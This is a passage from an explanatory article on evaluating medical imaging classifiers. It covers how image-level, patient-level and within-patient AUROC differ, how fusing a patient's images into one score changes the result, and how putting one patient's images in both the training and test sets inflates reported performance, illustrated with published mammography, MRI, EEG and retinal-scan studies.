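Any difference between sick and healthy patients can help a classifier rank between-patient pairs correctly, whether or not it has to do with the disease. Suppose a classifier only estimates the patient's age and gives all of a patient's images the same score. Every within-patient pair is then a tie, so the within-patient AUROC is 0.5. If the disease is much more common in old people, the between-patient AUROC could still be high, and so could the image-level AUROC, which is computed almost entirely from between-patient pairs.

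The gap can also go the other way. Suppose each patient's anatomy shifts all of that patient's scores by an amount unrelated to disease, with a variance of 0.5. Scores also vary from image to image with a variance of 0.5, and disease adds 1 to the score of any image that shows it. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, the score of a diseased image minus the score of a healthy image from another patient has mean 1 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If both images come from the same patient, the shift cancels out, so the variance is 1 and the AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.84.

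Researchers can use the comparison to check whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained networks to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million tissue slides. Each of their clusters was a group of cases with similar diagnoses, not a single patient. In the cluster of breast cases dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump, 30% of patients were aged 20 to 34, compared with 10% across all breast cases. A network might therefore use signs of fibroadenoma as a shortcut for predicting that a patient is young.

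Diagnosis seems to explain little of the networks' performance, because their AUROCs fell only slightly when Chen and colleagues compared cases within the same diagnosis cluster. For age group in breast tissue, the AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.874. Across all organs, the average drop was 0.022 for age group, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. However, the clusters were coarse (ten for all breast cases), and diagnoses still varied within them.

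The same reasoning applies when the clusters are hospitals and the items are patients. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue that a model should be judged within hospitals if doctors will use it to choose among their own patients. (They already cited earlier proposals to separate within-cluster from between-cluster comparisons, although Sudjianto and Liu call their own decomposition the first formal one.) Their model predicts death within six months of a brain injury from the patient's age, motor response and pupil reactions. They measured its discrimination with the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. The index is how often, in a pair of patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies first.

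Among 2,081 patients in 35 European centres, the overall index was 0.80 and the average within-centre index was 0.77. Among 1,421 patients in 21 Asian centres, they were 0.74 and 0.75. These differences are small and have opposite signs. The index varied much more between centres. For a new centre like the European ones, its 95% prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 0.95. A hospital considering the model would learn more from that interval than from either average.

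### Patients with many images count for more

The 0.77 also depended on how van Klaveren and colleagues averaged over the centres. It comes from a random-effects analysis, which allows for real differences between centres. Weighting every centre equally gave 0.75, and weighting centres by the precision of their estimates gave 0.84. One centre had 494 of the 2,081 patients and another had 107 of the 553 deaths, so weights based on size let one or two centres dominate. Weighting by precision also favoured a small centre whose estimate had an unusually small standard error. In the Asian centres, where performance varied less, the choice of weights mattered much less.

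An image-level AUROC involves the same kind of choice, though researchers rarely make it on purpose. Each patient's weight is the number of images that happen to be in the dataset. Suppose a test set has ten diseased patients. Nine have one image each, and on average these images outscore 70% of the healthy images. The tenth is an easy case with 11 images, all of which outscore every healthy image. The image-level AUROC is

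(9 × 0.70 + 11 × 1.00) / 20 = 0.865

With the ten patients weighted equally, it is

(9 × 0.70 + 1 × 1.00) / 10 = 0.73

The classifier looks much better in the first calculation because more than half of the diseased images come from the patient it classifies best. If the tenth patient's images had outscored only 40% of the healthy ones, the image-level AUROC would have been 0.535 and the equally weighted AUROC 0.67.

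The effect of unequal image counts on the AUROC therefore depends on whether patients with more images are easier or harder to rank correctly. For the diseased patients in this example, the image-level figure minus the equally weighted figure equals the covariance between a patient's number of images and the share ranked correctly, divided by the average number of images. That is 0.27 / 2 = 0.135 in the easy case. If the number of images is unrelated to how easy the patient is to rank, the difference is zero on average, but it can be large in a small sample.

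In practice, the number of images a patient has may be related to how easy the patient is to classify. A large tumour appears on more slices of a scan than a small one and is probably easier to spot. But a photographer may take extra pictures of a patient whose first pictures were unclear. The most photographed infant in the study by Kian Ara and colleagues was an easy case.

Unequal image counts also make the estimate less precise. If all of a patient's images rank equally well, the 20 diseased images from ten patients in the example carry only as much information as about three equally weighted patients (20² divided by 130, the sum of the squared counts). Adding one easy or hard patient with many images could change the result substantially.

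To weight patients equally, researchers can give each image a weight of one divided by the number of images of that class from the same patient. The AUROC is then the probability that a random diseased image from a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy image from a random healthy patient. Because a patient with a single image counts as much as one with 11, equal weighting makes the estimate less precise if a patient's images are nearly independent. Even then, the image-weighted AUROC doesn't measure patient-level performance.

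### Combining a patient's images into one score

An AUROC with equal weights still evaluates images one at a time. Doctors usually look at all of a patient's images before making a decision, and researchers can approximate this by combining a classifier's image scores into one score per patient, a step known as fusion. The patient-level AUROC then compares patients instead of images.

Averaging is the simplest fusion rule. In the earlier example, disease adds 1 to the score and the variance is 0.5 between patients and 0.5 within them. Now let each patient have *m* images with the same label. Averaging leaves the difference of 1 and the between-patient variance unchanged but divides the within-patient variance by *m*:

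Patient-level AUROC = Φ(1 / √[2 × (0.5 + 0.5 / *m*)])

Averaging scores over eight images per patient raises the AUROC from 0.76, the value for one image, to 0.83. More images can't raise it above 0.84, because averaging doesn't reduce the variation between patients. The improvement depends on the ICC, which is 0.5 here. Eight images would raise the AUROC only to 0.77 if the ICC were 0.9, but to 0.98 if it were zero.

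This improvement is real as long as the clinic also has eight images of each patient, so a patient-level AUROC above the image-level one is not a sign of error. The figure to quote is 0.76 for a clinic that takes one image per patient and 0.83 for a clinic that takes eight, and swapping them would be misleading.

Averaging works less well if only some of the images show the disease. Suppose the eight images are four of each breast, and a sick patient has cancer in one breast. Researchers label the four images of that breast positive and the other four negative, but they label the patient positive. The average now rises by only 0.5, because half of the images are of a healthy breast. Taking the highest of the eight scores avoids some of this dilution. With the same variances as before, the AUROCs are:

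| Images that show the disease | One image at a time | Average of eight | Highest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.760 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
| Four of the eight | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.735 |

So we can't predict the patient-level AUROC from the image-level AUROC. Both rows have an image-level AUROC of 0.76, but fusion raises it in one row and lowers it in the other, and the better fusion rule also differs between the rows.

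Taking the highest score favors patients with more images, because they have more chances of getting a high score. For example, a classifier might give every image an independent random score in a dataset where sick patients have ten images and healthy ones have two. When one sick patient is compared with one healthy patient, the highest of their 12 scores belongs to the sick patient 10 times out of 12, so the patient-level AUROC is 0.83 even though the scores contain no information. Averaging would give 0.5, at least if the random scores have a symmetric distribution. Before researchers use the highest score, they should check whether sick and healthy patients have similar numbers of images. If they don't, sampling the same number of images from each patient removes the problem.

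### The same mammograms scored both ways

Antonijevic and Vidakovic (2026), in *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, report image-level and patient-level AUROC for the same predictions. In contrast-enhanced mammography, the patient receives an injection of iodine, which tends to collect in tumours. Each view of a breast then produces two images, one that resembles an ordinary mammogram and one that suppresses normal tissue so that the iodine stands out. A full examination includes two views of each breast, so it has eight images. The dataset had 1,880 images of 308 patients, with 2 to 10 images per patient.

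The classifier was a logistic regression that used 203 numerical features of each image to give that image a probability. In each split, a patient's images were either all in the training data or all in the test data. Antonijevic and Vidakovic also used images from only one of the dataset's two mammography machines, so the classifier couldn't gain anything by recognising the machine.

They assigned labels in two steps. First, every image of a breast received the most serious diagnosis given to any image of that breast. This changed the labels of some images in 47 breasts, where one image had been marked normal and another had not. Second, for each task they kept only the images in the two classes being compared, and called a patient positive if any remaining image belonged to the more serious class. For example, for normal versus malignant they removed the benign images, which excluded the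 57 patients who had only benign images. A patient with one benign and one normal breast then counted as normal.

The second step matters because 184 of the 308 patients had different diagnoses in their two breasts. Images of a cancer patient's normal breast count as negatives at the image level, but at the patient level their scores are averaged into a positive patient's score.

With averaging as the fusion rule, and 95% intervals from resampling whole patients, the results were:

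| Task | Image-level AUROC | Interval | Patient-level AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vs. malignant | 0.806 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.834 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Normal vs. benign or malignant | 0.698 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.648 | 0.57 to 0.72 |
| Benign vs. malignant | 0.710 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.708 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Normal vs. benign | 0.566 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.598 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

Patient-level AUROC is higher than image-level AUROC for two tasks, lower for one and about the same for the other. The two intervals in each row overlap, so chance may account for part of these gaps, though an interval for the paired difference would test this better.

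Antonijevic and Vidakovic explain the rise from 0.806 to 0.834 by noise. They say that a cancer patient has several images labelled "malignant" that look normal, and that each counts as an error at the image level, whereas averaging reduces their effect. This makes sense for views of the affected breast in which the tumour doesn't show. It doesn't work for the opposite breast, which they also mention, because their own labelling rule gives a normal opposite breast a normal label. Alternatively, cancer patients may have some trait, such as greater age, that raises the scores of both breasts. That would make their normal breasts look like false alarms at the image level but would help to identify the patients at the patient level. We would expect the fall from 0.698 to 0.648 if averaging in normal breasts dilutes the signal.

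For normal versus malignant, they also compared four fusion rules:

- average all of the patient's images
- average the images within each of the two views, then average the two results
- average within each view, then take the higher of the two results
- take the highest score of any image

The first three gave nearly the same AUROC. This is less surprising than it may seem for the third rule, because each view's average still mixes the two breasts. Taking the single highest score did clearly better:

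| Images used | Image level | Patient level, average | Patient level, highest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (low-energy) only | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.855 |
| Contrast only | 0.827 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Both | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.883 |

For the contrast images, the patient-level AUROC is lower than the image-level AUROC when each patient's image scores are averaged and higher when the maximum score is used, although the image scores are the same in both cases. The model that uses both kinds of image has the lowest AUROC at the image level and the highest at the patient level, perhaps because it has twice as many images of each patient to combine.

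The level of analysis can also affect which classifier looks better. Antonijevic and Vidakovic repeated the analysis with features from ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs. On the low-energy images, ResNet-50 was slightly ahead at the image level (0.833 against 0.823) but behind at the patient level with the highest-score rule (0.814 against 0.855). With both kinds of image, it was ahead at the image level (0.858 against 0.806) but about equal at the patient level (0.881 against 0.883). The patient-level intervals overlap, so these results don't establish which is better for patients, but ResNet-50 would have looked better in both comparisons if only image-level results had been reported.

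Taking the maximum did not help distinguish benign from malignant disease. With both kinds of image, it gave an AUROC of 0.690, compared with 0.708 for averaging. Antonijevic and Vidakovic suggest that benign and malignant lesions look too similar for any single image to be decisive. Differences in image counts might also partly explain the gain on the other task, since dropping the benign images leaves some patients with fewer images than others. A patient-level AUROC is fully described only if the study also states its fusion and labelling rules.

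### Reviews that compare different studies

Several meta-analyses have pooled patient-level studies separately from studies of images or lesions. *Application of Radiomics in Melanoma* (Falcone, Verkhovskaia et al., 2025) did this for ten models that use measurements from scans to predict how melanoma will respond to treatment. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 (0.82–0.96) for the six patient-level models and 0.74 (0.62–0.86) for the four lesion-level models. Falcone and colleagues conclude that the unit of analysis contributes to the variation in reported accuracy.

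*What Are Computer‐Assisted Methods Achieving in Fine‐Needle Aspiration Cytology of the Pancreas?* (Mirzan and Dina, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in ten studies of software that looks for cancer in pancreatic cells collected with a needle. The area under the summary ROC curve, which combines the sensitivity and specificity of several studies, was 0.962 for image-level studies and 0.919 for patient-level ones.

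The AUROC is 0.15 higher at the patient level in melanoma and 0.04 lower in pancreatic cytology. These differences may not come from the unit of analysis, because neither review scored the same set of predictions at both levels. The patient-level and lesion-level studies differ in their patients and methods, and sometimes in what they predict. In melanoma, one tumour can shrink while another grows in the same patient, so predicting a lesion's response is a different task from predicting the patient's.

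The melanoma gap is also only about twice its standard error, which is roughly 0.07 based on the two intervals. When Falcone and colleagues grouped the models by validation method instead, the gap was nearly as large: 0.92 for two models with internal validation and 0.79 for six with cross-validation. With so few models, we can't tell which difference between the studies explains the gap. In the pancreatic review, many image-level studies used curated images, which may be easier to classify than a patient's full set of images.

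The mammography study is better evidence about the unit of analysis because it uses the same patients and image scores at both levels. However, it covers only one dataset, and the direction of the difference between the two AUROCs varied with the task and the fusion rule. No general formula converts one AUROC to the other, so a reader who needs the patient-level figure has to get it from the researchers or calculate it from the individual scores.

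### Which decision needs which AUROC

Genders and colleagues advise matching the level of reporting to the clinical decision, and a single patient can raise several decisions. Teaching material from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a patient with a mass in the kidney. Outlining the mass, judging whether it is malignant and predicting survival all have different sampling units and different measures of performance. For decisions that involve ranking, the matching AUROCs are:

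| Decision | Matching AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a screened person back for more tests | Patient-level, with the fusion rule that the clinic will use |
| Which of a patient's arteries, breasts or lesions to treat | Within-patient, from patients who have both diseased and healthy ones |
| What to do about a patient who has only one image | Image-level, with patients weighted equally |
| Which of a hospital's patients to treat first | Within-hospital, over patients |
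| Which images in an archive to review first | Image-level, with every image counting once |

For screening, the patient-level AUROC uses one score per patient, so the ordinary formulas for the margin of error apply again, unless the patients come in families or other groups. But it ignores location. If a patient has cancer in the left breast and the classifier gives its highest score to an image of the right breast, the highest-score rule still counts this as a success. That may be acceptable if a radiologist will examine both breasts anyway, but not if the software's output determines where to take a biopsy.

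The within-patient AUROC uses only patients with both diseased and healthy images. These patients may be unusual, for instance because their disease is at an early stage and hasn't spread to the other side, so the result may not hold for other patients. Researchers also have to choose again how to weight patients, since a patient with five diseased and five healthy images supplies 25 pairs, while a patient with one of each supplies one.

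In the angiography study, a doctor deciding whether a patient has any significant disease needs to compare the 23 patients with at least one diseased artery with the 13 who had none, which makes 299 pairs of patients. A surgeon choosing between a patient's two arteries needs the 14 within-patient pairs. The published AUROC of 0.984 averages over 1,044 pairs of arteries and doesn't directly measure performance on either task.

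## What happens when one patient's images are in both training and test sets

Image-level and patient-level AUROCs can differ even when every test patient is new to the classifier. If some test patients also supplied training images, both figures can be too high, by an amount that varies widely between studies.

### How recognising a patient becomes a correct diagnosis

Suppose a researcher has brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and takes eight slices from each scan. The researcher shuffles all 1,600 slices together and holds back a fifth for testing. The chance that the other seven slices from a test slice's scan are also all in the test set is about 0.2⁷, or one in 78,000. Almost every test slice therefore comes from a brain that also appears in the network's training set.

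During training, the network can learn signs of the disease that many patients share, such as shrunken tissue, or it can learn what each person's brain looks like, along with that person's label. Both work equally well on the training slices, and the second may be easier. When the same patients are in the test set, each brain the network recognises is scored as a correct diagnosis. The network doesn't need names or patient numbers to do this. A safety classifier could use the source of a prompt in the same way.

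A rough model shows how much recognition can add. Suppose the network recognises the patient in a share *q* of the test images and gives those images the right label with full confidence. On the other images it does as well as it would on new patients, with accuracy *a* and AUROC *A*. Then

Accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *a*

AUROC = 1 − (1 − *q*)² × (1 − *A*)

The second formula has a square because the network can put a pair in the wrong order only if it recognises neither image. If the disease leaves no trace in the images, *a* and *A* are both 0.5, and the network does no better than chance on new patients. Yet a network that recognises half of the images has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.875, and one that recognises 90% of them has an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.995.

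As Antonijevic and Vidakovic point out, a split by image measures how well a classifier does on new images of patients in its training set. That could be the right measure for a seizure detector tuned to one person with many hours of labelled recordings. But a diagnostic tool has to work on people whose diagnosis nobody knows yet, so researchers need to test it with a group-wise split, which keeps all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

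### Brain scans with real labels and random ones

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained the same three networks on both kinds of split to measure the effect. Two of the networks were variants of one design. The scans came from two public Alzheimer's collections (OASIS and ADNI), a public Parkinson's collection (PPMI) and a small private one (Versilia), with eight slices per person. Half of the people in every dataset were healthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

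Yagis and colleagues reported accuracy per slice, not AUROC. The table averages their three networks, and the last column uses the accuracy formula above to estimate *q*:

| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 90% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 55.4% | 99.2% | 98% |
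| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 87% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 90% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 91% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 89% |

The networks could not detect Parkinson's disease in new people at all, yet the split by slice gave them an accuracy of about 95%. The gap between the two splits is 27 to 30 percentage points in the large Alzheimer's datasets and 46 to 47 in the Parkinson's datasets. This doesn't mean that the Parkinson's data leaked more. The implied share recognised is about the same, but the networks had more wrong answers for recognition to correct. (The abstract gives a larger gap of 55 points for Versilia, but that is the result of one network.)

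For the experiment in the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people in the OASIS dataset a random label and applied it to all eight of that person's slices. Nothing in a brain scan could predict these labels. The networks did no better than guessing when the data were split by person, but they were right about 95% of the time when the data were split by slice, almost as often as with the real diagnoses. An accuracy of 95% with a split by slice is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about Alzheimer's disease.

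The experiment also casts doubt on Hon and Khan's reported accuracy of up to 96.25% on the same OASIS scans with a similar network. Their published code suggested that they had split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues tested two versions of that network and got 94% to 97% accuracy when they split by slice, but 66% when they split by person.

The size of the gap depends partly on how well the networks do on new people, and these networks did rather badly. Several reached 100% accuracy on their training data, a sign of overfitting. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing overfitting might have raised accuracy on new people and narrowed the gap. But they also cite an independent study by Wen and colleagues that found a gap despite a larger dataset and better performance on new people. In that study of 666 people from ADNI, accuracy was 79% with a split by person and 100% with a split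 by slice.

### Identifying people without seeing a diagnosis

A clear example of the effect on AUROC comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds. Segments from one person resemble one another and share a diagnosis, much like slices of a scan.

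Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used EEG recordings of 63 people, 33 of them with major depression. They divided the recordings into 8,267 two-second segments, about 131 per person. For each segment, they calculated the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes, then trained a logistic regression on these features. The AUROC for depression was 0.9996 when they split the data into training and test sets by segment, and 0.939 when they split it by person.

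A difference of 0.061 is large when the lower AUROC is already 0.939. The classifier misordered about 6% of pairs when the people were new and 0.04% when their data was also in the training set. Averaging each person's scores did not remove the leak. The person-level AUROC was 1.000 with the split by segment and 0.959 with the split by person.

Ugail and colleagues then tested whether identity alone could explain the higher figure. They trained a second classifier, without showing it any diagnoses, to identify which of the 63 people a segment came from. After training, they looked up the diagnoses of the people it identified. This gave a person-level AUROC of 1.000 for depression.

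This shows that a classifier could match the score from the leaking split without learning anything about depression. It does not show that the first classifier worked this way, and the AUROC of 0.939 on new people suggests that the recordings contain a real signal. Any classifier that can tell people apart will pass this test if each person has a single diagnosis, so a high score from a leaking split is weak evidence that a classifier detects depression.

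Training on one visit and testing on another would still leak information about who the patient is. Ugail and colleagues recorded 15 people repeatedly over 199 days. A classifier trained on segments from the first day identified the right person 75% of the time on the last day, compared with 98.7% on other segments from the first day and 6.7% by guessing. Scans can have the same problem if a patient has several scans of the same tissue, even when all the slices of each scan are kept in the same set.

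### A public test set with the leak built in

A dataset can also come with a bad split. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, examined three public datasets of optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image thin layers of tissue. The best known, usually called Kermany's dataset, contains retinal scans of 5,319 patients and had been downloaded more than 14,500 times. It comes already divided into training and test images.

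In version 2 of the dataset, Tampu and colleagues found that 92% of the 968 test images came from people who also had images in the training set. They also found test images that closely resembled training images of the same eye disease in the same person. Anyone who used the split supplied with this version would have had leakage. In version 3, no patient number appears in both sets.

Tampu and colleagues trained a small network to classify each image as showing a normal retina or one of three diseases. Its mean AUROC over the four classes was 0.993 on version 2 as supplied, 0.953 when they pooled the images and split them again at random, and 0.890 when they split them by person.

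Results on version 3 suggest that leakage does not explain the whole drop from 0.993 to 0.890. The supplied test set shares no patients with the training set, yet the network's AUROC on it was 0.964, compared with 0.911 when Tampu and colleagues made their own split by person. Something other than shared patients must explain that gap, perhaps easier test images. The comparison between 0.953 and 0.890 is safer because both figures are averages over 50 rounds of training with new splits. Shared patients raised AUROC by about 0.06 in that comparison.

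Tampu and colleagues also tried to detect leakage automatically with random labels, but the result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.071 for version 2 as supplied, and much higher for the others). This may be because they trained the network on random labels but scored it against the original ones. A network that recognised a patient would then return a random label unrelated to the original one. In the experiment by Yagis and colleagues, each person kept the same random label in training and testing, so recognising a person improved the test score and revealed the leak.

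### A disputed AUROC of 0.98

These experiments show the size of the leak because they compare two splits of the same data. Published studies usually report only one split, and sometimes readers can't tell which kind it was.

Ha, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Prior to Initiation of Chemotherapy, Can We Predict Breast Tumor Response?*, trained a network to predict from MRI scans taken before treatment whether a breast tumour would respond to chemotherapy completely, partly or not at all. They used 3,107 slices from 141 patients, about 22 per tumour. The network had an accuracy of 88% and an average AUROC of 0.98.

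Brunekreef (2024), in *Letter to the Editor Regarding Article "Prior to Initiation of Chemotherapy"*, suggested that leakage could explain these results. Response to chemotherapy depends on many things a scan may not show, and similar studies had done much worse. In the largest one Brunekreef knew of, with 536 patients, no model that used only images reached an AUROC of 0.8. Ha and colleagues wrote that they set aside 20% of "the data" for testing, but did not say whether they meant patients or slices.

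To see whether a leak could produce such a result, Brunekreef trained a network on a public dataset of 282 breast cancer patients with about 33 slices each. The network had a slightly simpler task, which was to predict whether any cancer would remain after chemotherapy. The AUROC was 0.99 and the accuracy 97% when the data were split by slice, but 0.42 and 69% when they were split by patient. An AUROC of 0.42 is compatible with guessing, which would give 0.5 on average. The test set was a fifth of the patients, or about 56 people, roughly 12 of whom had a complete response. With so few, the standard error of an uninformative classifier's AUROC is about 0.09.

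This shows only that a leak could have produced the published figure. Brunekreef says in a blog post, *reporting concerns on data leakage*, that there is "no hard evidence" of a split by slice. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 142 patients, and wrote that 80% of the "cases" went into the training set. If "cases" meant patients, the split may have been sound.

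The published results also fit a split by slice better than a split by patient, although this evidence is circumstantial. Ha and colleagues' table of predictions averages over five models, and its entries add up to 621.4 slices, exactly a fifth of 3,107. If all five models used one test set, as the text says, a group of 28 patients would come that close to a fifth of the slices only by luck, since some tumours take up more slices than others. If each model had a different fifth of the data, the average would be 621.4 however the data were divided, but a split by patient should make the counts vary a good deal from model to model. The number of complete-response slices that the models classified correctly has a standard deviation of only 4.4, while a single patient supplies about 22 slices.

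Only Ha and colleagues can settle the question. Brunekreef posted a public comment in September 2023 and then emailed the lead author twice. The journal looked into the matter, left the article unchanged and invited a letter. When the letter came out on 30 April 2024, Brunekreef knew of no response from Ha and colleagues, and the article had 125 citations.

### Why the mammograms leaked so little

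Leakage does not always inflate results this much. When Antonijevic and Vidakovic repeated their classification of normal and malignant mammograms with a split by image instead of by patient, the image-level AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.818. This difference is only a few times larger than the variation they saw between random splits.

This table lists the studies that report AUROC for both kinds of split. The last column uses the AUROC formula from the start of the section and is a rough guide, especially for the retinal scans, where the AUROC is an average over several classes.

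| Study | Data | People | Items per person | AUROC, split by item | AUROC, split by person | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunekreef | Breast MRI | 282 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 87% |
| Tampu and colleagues | Retinal scans, Srinivasan's dataset | 45 | 72 | 0.985 | 0.817 | 71% |
| Ugail and colleagues | Brain recordings | 63 | 131 | 0.9996 | 0.939 | 92% |
| Tampu and colleagues | Retinal scans, Kermany's version 3 | 5,319 | 21 | 0.950 | 0.911 | 25% |
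| Antonijevic and Vidakovic | Mammograms | 251 | 5 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 3% |
| Tampu and colleagues | Breast tissue | 45 | 411 | 1.000 | 0.996 | over 60% |

The breast tissue result in the last row shows why a small difference in AUROC can mislead. The task was so easy that the classifier made almost no mistakes on new people, so recognising patients could barely raise its AUROC. On the mammograms, the classifier had plenty of room to improve but gained very little, so it can't have recognised many patients.

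Antonijevic and Vidakovic attribute the small gap to their patients having about eight moderately similar images each instead of dozens of nearly identical slices. The number of images can't be the main reason, because Yagis and colleagues also used eight per person and found a gap of about 30 points. Similarity is a more plausible reason. Slices of one brain show much the same anatomy, while a patient's mammograms differ in breast, angle and type of image. Altered copies of a single image are even more alike. Researchers often add rotated or flipped versions of their images to the training data, and if they do this before splitting, versions of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets.

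**Whether a patient's images share a label.** Recognising a patient helps a model most when all of that patient's images have the same label. Most of the mammography patients had different diagnoses in their two breasts, so recognising the patient often wasn't enough to determine an image's label.

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with brain recordings, using accuracy rather than AUROC. For Alzheimer's disease, where each of 98 people had one diagnosis, accuracy was 99.8% with a split by segment and 53.0% with a split by person. For epileptic seizures, where each of 14 patients had segments with and without a seizure, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. Knowing the patient doesn't reveal whether a seizure is under way, but it may still help if each person's seizures have their own pattern. A split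 by segment can also put segments of one seizure in both the training and test sets. The two experiments used different networks and different numbers of people, so whether the label varies within a patient may not explain the whole difference between their results.

**The number of patients.** With fewer people, a network has less to memorise but also less data from which to learn the disease. Yagis and colleagues saw both effects when they drew ten random samples of 34 people from the OASIS dataset. Accuracy on new people fell from 67% to 55%, while accuracy with the leaking split rose from 97% to 99%. Small studies therefore tend to have the most inflated results, as well as the widest margins of error when these are calculated correctly. The retinal scans show a similar pattern. With the same network, the implied share recognised was 71% in the dataset of 45 people and 25% in the one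 with 5,319, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

We expect leakage to inflate the scores of **more flexible models** more, because a model that can't represent the differences between patients can't use them. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other factors. Yagis and colleagues found no consistent order among their three networks, and Tampu and colleagues used a network with only two convolutional layers, very few by current standards.

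A simple model can also memorise individuals. Ugail and colleagues and Antonijevic and Vidakovic both used logistic regression but got opposite results. One likely reason is the number of features relative to the number of people. Ugail and colleagues had at least 190 features for 63 people, and with more features than people, a linear model can usually fit any assignment of labels to the people's average features. Antonijevic and Vidakovic had fewer features than patients (203 for 251) and added a penalty that shrinks the weights of features and drops some features altogether. Both differences leave the model less capacity to memorise individuals.

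The mammography result is reassuring only for that combination of images, labels and model. It doesn't justify splitting by image in other mammography studies, because a large network trained on the same images might recognise far more patients. Checking whether it does requires splitting by patient, which makes the split by image unnecessary.

### Why a correct confidence interval does not repair the split

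A confidence interval shows how much the AUROC might have changed with a different sample of test patients. Leakage changes the value around which the AUROC varies from sample to sample, and no method for computing the interval can detect this change from the test scores.

The cluster bootstrap doesn't correct the inflation either, because the classifier was trained on images from the test patients and the AUROC is therefore inflated in every resample. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 on new patients, but a leaking split gives 0.95 with a correctly computed standard error of 0.02. The 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 0.99. If the researchers collect four times as many patients and the leak stays as large, the interval narrows to 0.93 to 0.97, so the estimate looks more certain but is still 0.15 too high.

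Leaking splits also tend to produce narrow intervals, because the model can recognize patients about equally well whichever images end up in the test set. A stable result is therefore not evidence that the figure is right. In the Alzheimer's experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 99.1% to 100% with the split by segment and from 43.1% to 64.8% with the split by person. When Ugail and colleagues repeated their random splits ten times, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.0004 for splits by segment and 0.045 for splits by person.

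Researchers can't subtract a standard amount for leakage either. In the table above, the difference between the two splits ranges from 0.004 to 0.57, and the implied share recognised can be calculated only when both AUROCs are known. Drawing a new test set from the same pool doesn't fix the problem if the trained classifier stays the same, because it has already learned from most of the patients in that pool. Researchers have to split by patient and train again, or test the existing classifier only on patients it has never seen. For version 2 of Kermany's dataset, the second option would leave about 77 of the 968 test images.

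## How often imaging studies use the wrong unit, and how choosing the best result adds inflation

An experiment can show how much a bad split or a wrongly computed margin of error distorts the results from one dataset. Finding out how many published studies have these faults is harder, because many papers report too little about their patients for reviewers to tell. Reviewers also need to count the two faults separately, because only a bad split can raise the AUROC itself.

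### Studies that treated one patient's images as independent

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Anti-VEGF Treatment Response* (Al-Harbi, Alkuwaiti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of AI models that predict whether injections will help patients with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. Seven studies (39%) included both eyes of individual patients without adjusting for the clustering. Four used one eye per patient, and the other seven didn't report enough to tell. Among the 11 studies with a clear answer, nearly two-thirds failed to adjust.

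These studies probably overstated their precision by a moderate amount. Where the data allowed an estimate, the design effect was between 1.38 and 1.89, so the true standard error was 1.17 to 1.37 times the naive one. The design effect can't exceed 2 with two eyes per patient, but it can be much higher with dozens of slices or thousands of video frames. At least three studies in the meta-analysis by Al-Harbi and colleagues did not adjust for confirmed or probable clustering, so the interval around its pooled sensitivity (82.1% to 90.1%) is probably too narrow as well.

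Researchers make the same mistake in studies without AI. In *Characteristics of Study Design and Statistical Analysis in OCT-Based Studies of Neurodegeneration*, Caplash, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed 134 studies of retinal scans in diseases such as multiple sclerosis, all published in leading journals. Of the 53 that used the eye as the unit of analysis and included both eyes, 15 (28%) ignored the correlation between a person's two eyes. Studies in neurology journals adjusted for it 88% of the time, compared with 52% in ophthalmology journals, which is surprising because ophthalmologists routinely measure paired eyes.

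Other reviews count the studies that could have made the error, rather than those that did. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* (van Sinderen, Langermans and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 studies in which specialists diagnosed skin lesions remotely from magnified photographs. In 29 studies some patients had several lesions, and in seven each patient had only one. The other 13 gave the number of lesions but not the number of patients, so readers can't tell whether there was clustering to adjust for.

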